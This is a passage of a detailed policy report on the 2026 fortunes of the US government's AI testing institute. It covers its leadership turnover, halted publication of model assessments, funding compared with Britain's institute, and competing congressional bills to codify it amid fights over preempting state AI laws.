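The episode changed what companies asked for. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts." It also promised "designated government partners" earlier access to important models, along with staff and computing power to help test them. The promise did not single out the institute, which was one of several agencies Anthropic had been working with. Cybersecurity Dive found that the wider industry was still worried about how arbitrarily the administration decided which models could be available. Companies in that position want predictable rules above all, and a process could provide those without publishing anything.

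### A resignation and a letter from Congress

Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. The department confirmed this to Axios, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director. According to Bennet, an official said everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was interim. If so, the department had not made this clear in April, when its spokesman called Fall "the next Director" and praised the scientific leadership he would bring. Commerce officials expected to name a successor within weeks, but in November the institute still had no permanent director, and Raman was running both it and NIST.

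Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. Khanna (2026) asked why the White House had ousted both directors, why the department had taken down the page on testing agreements, and why officials had blocked the institute's model assessments. Fall resigned for reasons that nobody has made public, so the evidence does not show that the White House ousted both directors. Khanna was more precise about the blocked assessments. He cited the July assessment of Kimi K3, so he knew that some reports were still appearing, and he focused on the missing findings about propaganda and censorship.

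Budd and Khanna disagree about most things, but both cited China to make their case, which was probably a good tactic with this administration. As a result, their best arguments were for publishing findings about Chinese models, and NIST had partly resumed doing that by the time Khanna wrote. Neither asked specifically for findings about American models.

Khanna wanted an answer by 1 September, and the department does not appear to have given one publicly. In October, Zoe Lofgren complained that the department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). A member of the minority party can do little to force a reply, since she cannot issue a subpoena on her own.

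That will change in January, because Democrats won the House in November. Lofgren said the morning after the election that she would seek to chair the Science Committee. A week later, House Science Committee Democrats announced that she had told more than 30 agencies, companies and individuals to preserve their records.

### A third name and a White House office

In August the administration finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News. For a while, the public could therefore read neither the institute's results on new American models nor the rules for testing them.

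The second renaming, in the autumn, seems to have mattered less than the first, because the institute's duties stayed the same. Some people outside government also adopted the president's term, "super intelligence." In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond explained why the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had renamed its own AI program. He used the term for persistent, goal-directed agents that outperform human experts in several ways, which is close to what some safety groups had long worried about.

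In early October, a week after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. He named four officials to lead it. As Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) points out, the force has no statutory authority, so it resembles the institute in that respect.

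On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. They did not publicly identify the office, which may or may not be the new Force. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute and instead pointed to the Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had requested from his council of science advisers.

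Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicize judgments about dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, or soften findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, which helped organize the April 2024 letter, said she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who could make policy in the public interest. Others thought a closer connection to Trump could give the institute more prominence, and perhaps more money.

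The second argument has merit. In June some of the institute's staff understood the model, but the people Trump listened to decided what to do about it. If the institute's director could speak to the White House before the next ban, a technical finding might prevent a bad decision or hasten a good one. Britain offers some support for this. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of its AI Security Institute, also advises the prime minister on AI, and that institute's findings still appear in American companies' safety documents.

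But the White House had already used its influence once in 2026, to stop the institute's reports. Closeness to the White House is much less dangerous when results are public, because outsiders can compare what the testers found with what the president's staff did about it. If the results stay private, an aide could ignore a finding or ask for a milder one, and nobody outside would know. There is no evidence that this has happened. An informal arrangement would also leave few documents for Lofgren to request.

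### Why companies may not mind unpublished results

The developers may have been silent about the halt because they keep the benefits of testing even if the institute publishes nothing. The institute tells a company privately about a flaw, and the company can fix it before an attacker finds it. Testing also lets the company show officials that it cooperates, which could matter a great deal after what happened to Fable.

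Publishing test results adds a risk for the company, because a bad result could put off customers, help a plaintiff or give a state legislator grounds for a new law. A good result would be welcome, but the company can announce that itself. If the institute tested ten models from one company and found something embarrassing in two, the company could advertise the other eight results and keep quiet about those two, unless the institute published them all.

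Careful customers who knew that ten tests had taken place would notice that two results were missing and suspect the worst, so the company might prefer to publish all the results. But customers can't do this unless they know about the tests, which is one reason the missing web page matters more than it seemed to in May. Without an official account of which companies had agreed to what, a company's silence is harder to interpret.

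American developers do benefit from published reports on their Chinese competitors, so they have a reason to want those reports to continue. A developer that sells itself as unusually safe also needs an outside tester whom people believe. Anthropic had made that argument since 2023, and a public report could have helped it in June, when it was in a dispute with the government over how safe its model was. By Anthropic's account, the government's own testers agreed with the company, but it had to tell the public so itself, after 18 days with its best model offline.

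## Congress in 2025 and 2026: money and new bills

Throughout these changes, Congress controlled the institute's funding and could still establish it in law. It continued to provide modest funding. Members of both parties also returned to the idea of establishing the institute in law, this time with White House support. By December 2026 Congress had not done so, partly because members had tied the proposal to the much more contentious question of whether federal law should override state AI laws.

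### Ten million dollars a year

For fiscal year 2024, Congress allowed NIST up to $10 million to set up the institute. Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, said in FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response* that she and Jay Obernolte had asked for another $10 million and not received it. For 2025, Congress passed a continuing resolution, which extends existing funding. The resolution held most accounts in this part of the budget at their 2024 level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*.

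| Fiscal year | What supporters requested | What Congress or a committee did |
|---|---|---|
| **2024** | $10 million more for the institute | Congress provided up to $10 million |
| **2025** | $47.7 million more for NIST's AI work | Congress held most accounts at the 2024 level |
| **2026** | The same $47.7 million | Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute, within at least $55 million for NIST's AI research |
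| **2027** | An increase of no stated size | A House committee proposed up to $15 million for the institute |

The institute also received money from the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created in 2017 to help civilian agencies start technology projects. In July 2024 the fund awarded the Commerce Department $10 million for the institute, MeriTalk reported. Stevens called the award a one-time grant, but Transformer describes it as a loan split across two years. By Transformer's count, the institute had about $15 million in 2026, from the $10 million appropriation and half of the loan.

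The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Report* (2026) recommends up to $15 million for 2027. If 2026 was the second year of the loan, this apparent 50 percent increase would only replace money that is running out. The committee also wants NIST to use part of the $15 million for grants on AI chip security and ways to verify the chips' locations. These grants may help enforce export controls, but they would leave less money for testing models.

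The same committee would give the institute a larger appropriation but cut NIST as a whole by $547 million, or about 30 percent. More than half of the cut would fall on construction. Excluding projects for outside partners, NIST's main research account would fall from about $844 million to $725 million.

Members of Congress still care more about NIST projects in their own states and districts than about the institute. For 2026, they gave NIST about $663 million for projects they had requested and let it spend up to about $10 million on expanding its AI work through the institute.

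### How much more Britain spends

Transformer reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the funding of the American one and more than three times the staff. If the American institute has $15 million, the British one has a little under $90 million. But other comparisons can use the same British figure and reach very different ratios:

- **Almost nine to one**, if they count only the $10 million appropriation.
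- **Almost six to one**, if they add half of the loan.
- **About 1.6 to one**, if they count the full $55 million for AI research at NIST.

Transformer's ratio best reflects what the two institutes could spend in 2026. The nine-to-one ratio is a better measure of what Congress has been willing to provide, because the loan is temporary. The lowest ratio is misleading because the $55 million also pays for AI research unrelated to testing frontier models.

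### What a line in a spending agreement protects

No statute establishes the institute, but the 2026 spending agreement gives it some protection by mentioning it by name. The explanatory statement, published as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*, directs departments not to cut any program it cites, or move the program's money, without approval from the appropriations committees. Departments must also give the committees 45 days' notice of planned layoffs. Section 505 of the act itself sets the procedures for moving money, so this protection does not rest only on the committees' wishes.

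A secretary who wanted to close the institute and spend its money elsewhere would therefore have to ask the committees or defy them. But the agreement sets no minimum funding for the institute. GAO's ruling on the medical research agency suggests that the department would have to spend NIST's research appropriation, but could use more of it for other AI research. Congress also has to renew the protection in each year's spending law, and the protection does not cover the institute's director or its findings.

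Congressional negotiators used the new name Lutnick had chosen and told NIST to continue testing AI models. They directed it to follow earlier committee instructions, which included comparing Chinese and American models.

The manufacturing centers did better in the same document than the institute, whose supporters got one sentence about money. The negotiators protected every center and told the Secretary to renew existing ones promptly and pass at least 85 percent of the centers' money directly to them.

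### The return of the 2024 idea

In early 2026 Obernolte told a House hearing that he would soon introduce a bill to make the institute permanent. He said it was "unhealthy" for each administration to create a new agency for the same work. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that codifying the institute was an important part of the administration's AI agenda, MeriTalk reported. Kratsios's support undercut Cruz's old objection that the institute was an extension of Biden's policies. But Kratsios wanted the institute to focus on standards, so he did not necessarily support everything it was doing.

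The four original sponsors reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate on 26 February. They kept the testbeds, prize competitions and public datasets, along with some of the Republican additions from 2024, including audits of temporary fellows and conditions on China's entry into standards alliances. MeriTalk also lists safeguards against chemical, biological and cyber threats among the bill's requirements. Cruz now chaired the Commerce Committee (Axios, *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*), which does not appear to have voted on the new version.

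Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a much more ambitious draft on 4 June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would authorize $100 million a year for the institute from 2027 to 2029, ten times its 2026 appropriation and probably more than Britain spends. The institute would stay in the Commerce Department but could move out of NIST. It would license private auditors to check large developers' safety practices and would have to publish periodic summaries of the auditors' findings.

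The institute could also charge fees to the auditors and the largest developers, and spend the money without waiting for an appropriation. This would make it less dependent on Congress and the White House, but partly dependent on companies it oversees. The fees would be compulsory, so the companies could not withhold them to punish an unwelcome finding.

Obernolte and Trahan never formally introduced this draft and instead tried to pass parts of it separately. The part on the institute got furthest. In late June the House Science Committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, which would authorize $20 million a year.

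Obernolte called that amount "insufficient." According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, he offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million and then withdrew it. Committee chairman Brian Babin also wanted a higher figure and promised to work on it later. According to Transformer, a House procedural rule kept the bill from authorizing more than $20 million. Appropriators could still provide less than the bill authorizes.

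The bill then stalled. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. There is no sign that either chamber has voted on a bill for the institute since then, or that negotiators have added one to the annual defense bill. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will expire, as the 2024 bills did.

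### What the Science Committee's bill would fix in law

The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text before the House Science Committee, would settle more than the 2024 House bill would have. It would still leave many of the decisions that caused trouble in 2026 to the Commerce Secretary or a director the Secretary appoints.

| | Fixed by the bill | Left to officials |
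|---|---|---|
| **Name** | Center for AI Security and Innovation | Nothing while the law is in force |
| **Location** | Inside NIST | Whether to study a move elsewhere in the department |
| **Duties** | Evaluate American and foreign adversaries' systems; offer voluntary testing agreements | Which systems to cover, how many to test and when |
| **Director** | The Secretary must appoint a qualified one within three months | Whom to appoint, and whether to dismiss that person |
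| **Publication** | No release of a company's information without its consent | Whether to publish any evaluation |
| **Access to the White House** | The director takes part in White House processes on AI policy | Whether to follow the director's advice |
| **Duration** | Five years | Nothing; only Congress could extend it |

The clearest improvement is that the new bill, unlike the 2024 House bill, would require evaluations of American systems as well as those of foreign adversaries. But the director, in coordination with the White House science office and others, would define which systems count, and a narrow definition could exclude models the administration would prefer not to examine. The bill also would not require tests before release, and developers could still refuse to sign agreements.

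The director "may" release evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate." This discretion could have helped the institute in June 2026, because an official who ordered a halt would have been interfering with a decision that Congress had given to the director. But the Secretary could respond by choosing a more cautious director. An earlier text, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would have required the center to publish its standards and guidelines. The substitute, dated six days later, dropped that duty. It also required publications to go through NIST's usual internal review, but only where the director thinks this practicable and appropriate.

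The provision on White House access might have made a difference when the government took Anthropic's models offline. The director would have had a legal right to join any AI policy process convened by the president's office, and could have sent assessments directly to the National Security Council. But the provision would not stop the White House from pressing the institute to change its conclusions.

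Transformer reports that some legislators have discussed moving the institute to the Energy, State or Defense Department, because Commerce's job of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. It also writes that the bill "calls for" a study of moving the institute out of NIST. But the study is optional and would cover only moves within Commerce. Under the bill, the Secretary "may" conduct it, so a secretary who wants to keep the institute where it is can decline.

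The bill is carelessly drafted in places. It authorizes money for six fiscal years but ends after five, and its table of contents still uses the name that the bill would replace.

If this bill had been law since January 2025, the institute would have been harder to close or rename. The White House could still have had the director removed, and a compliant successor could have withheld every report on an American model. According to Transformer, codification will "help insulate it from political influence." That seems right about the institute's existence but optimistic about its independence.

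### How the statute became tied to state AI laws

The 2024 bills would have made the institute permanent without overriding state laws. By 2026 many Republicans and technology companies wanted a single national standard that would preempt the growing number of state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at those laws. MeriTalk reported that Republican legislators were then working with the administration on a framework for Congress.

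Preemption made the institute more important to the negotiations. If Congress stops states from regulating AI developers, it has to decide what the federal government will do instead. The institute already had testing experience and agreements with leading developers, and a statute for it appealed to both parties. Obernolte and Trahan could therefore offer Democrats a stronger institute and mandatory audits, and offer Republicans and the companies preemption.

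The June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to a news story on ArcaMax. States could still have regulated how people use AI. A document from Trahan's office lists a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data among those the draft would override. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored the draft, is quoted in FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* as saying that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would make it harder for American companies to compete with China.

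Most Democrats thought the preemption clause was too broad, and Transformer concluded that it had "all but killed" the draft's chances in this Congress. Some Republicans disliked preemption too. Chip Roy, a conservative from Texas, called it a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Legislators could now reject a bill that made the institute permanent because they opposed preemption, even if they had no objection to the institute.

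The dispute does not fully explain why Congress failed to codify the institute, because the Science Committee's bill contained no general preemption clause, only the 2024 House bill's limit on regulators' use of what companies share. House leaders may have had no time for the bill. They may also have wanted to save a popular measure for a larger package, since passing it alone would have left legislators seeking votes for preemption with less to offer. This second explanation is only an inference from the incentives.

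### How the 2024 coalition divided

The organizations that signed the 2024 letters already disagreed over whether the institute should lead to stronger laws or make them unnecessary, and preemption forced them to take sides.

The Software & Information Industry Association had raised preemption in 2024, and OpenAI, Google and TechNet had asked for it in March 2025. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* presents the opposing case in response to a revised bill on advanced AI that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in late July. ARI's president, Brad Carson, welcomed some of the changes but objected that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the private auditing system meant to oversee companies would take years to set up. He also feared that courts might apply the preemption clause to laws protecting patients and consumers. Unlike the June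 draft, the new bill set no end date for preemption.

Not every safety advocate was as critical. In Trahan's announcement, reproduced by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on auditing AI, praised the narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions. Democrats also disagreed among themselves. Scott Peters of California supported the new bill because it set uniform standards instead of a state-by-state system, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office.

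The dispute also entered election campaigns. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, favors a national framework over separate state laws. Carson helped found a rival network, Public First, to which Anthropic gave $20 million. ARI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all signed the October 2024 letter, but leading figures from ARI and OpenAI were now backing opposing campaigns.

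However, Anthropic had been circulating a confidential bill in Congress that would have overridden some state laws. Politico published the bill in October 2026. Anthropic said the wording was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026).

The old allies still agreed on funding. In its April 2026 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for a larger budget. The Software & Information Industry Association, the software company Workday, Public Knowledge and the Center for AI Safety's political arm also signed. The signers wrote that NIST's tests and standards were "prerequisites for an effective federal AI governance framework," but did not say whether that framework should override state laws.

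The November election changed the negotiations. Just after it, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Some free-market groups still considered preemption essential. When Cantwell published her own framework for advanced AI in October, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, argued that a federal law had to be "unifying" and "preemptive" to benefit consumers and industry.

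### What a stronger regulator would mean for the institute

The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, gave a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, the main oversight jobs that the June draft had planned for the institute. This official would write rules, receive reports of safety incidents, and license and oversee the auditors, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the office. The institute would apparently have stayed at NIST without a statute, while a more powerful office in the same department took over the work that might have made it influential.

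Trahan later revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) covers the new version alongside two other proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Leaving those laws in place removes the main objection to the June draft, but may make it harder to win Republican votes. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

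| Proposal | Who would test models | Likely effect on the institute |
|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act, revised** | Independent organizations | A new regulator could overshadow it |
| **MONITOR Act** | Independent organizations, before the government approves a release | A new regulator could overshadow it |
| **SAFE AI Act** | Government evaluators inside AI companies | It would gain power over developers |

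The first two proposals could weaken the institute without closing it. If a developer has to satisfy an independent tester, it has less reason to volunteer its models and staff for government tests. The institute might still write the methods the testers use, which is close to NIST's traditional work, or Congress might merge it into the new regulator.

The SAFE AI Act would change the institute most. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let the institute require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. The institute could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research. In July 2024 the institute's supporters recommended it to Congress as a body with no regulatory authority, and some of them would probably oppose giving it this much. Even if the institute found a model dangerous, the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee,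 would decide whether to block it. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The bill Anthropic circulated would have given the government less power to act on test results. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not have needed a license, and that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The institute's findings could have been important evidence in such a case, but the institute's formal role under the bill is unclear.

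Legislators have also proposed smaller additions to the work of the institute, which Congress has still not established in law. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the institute to track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development.
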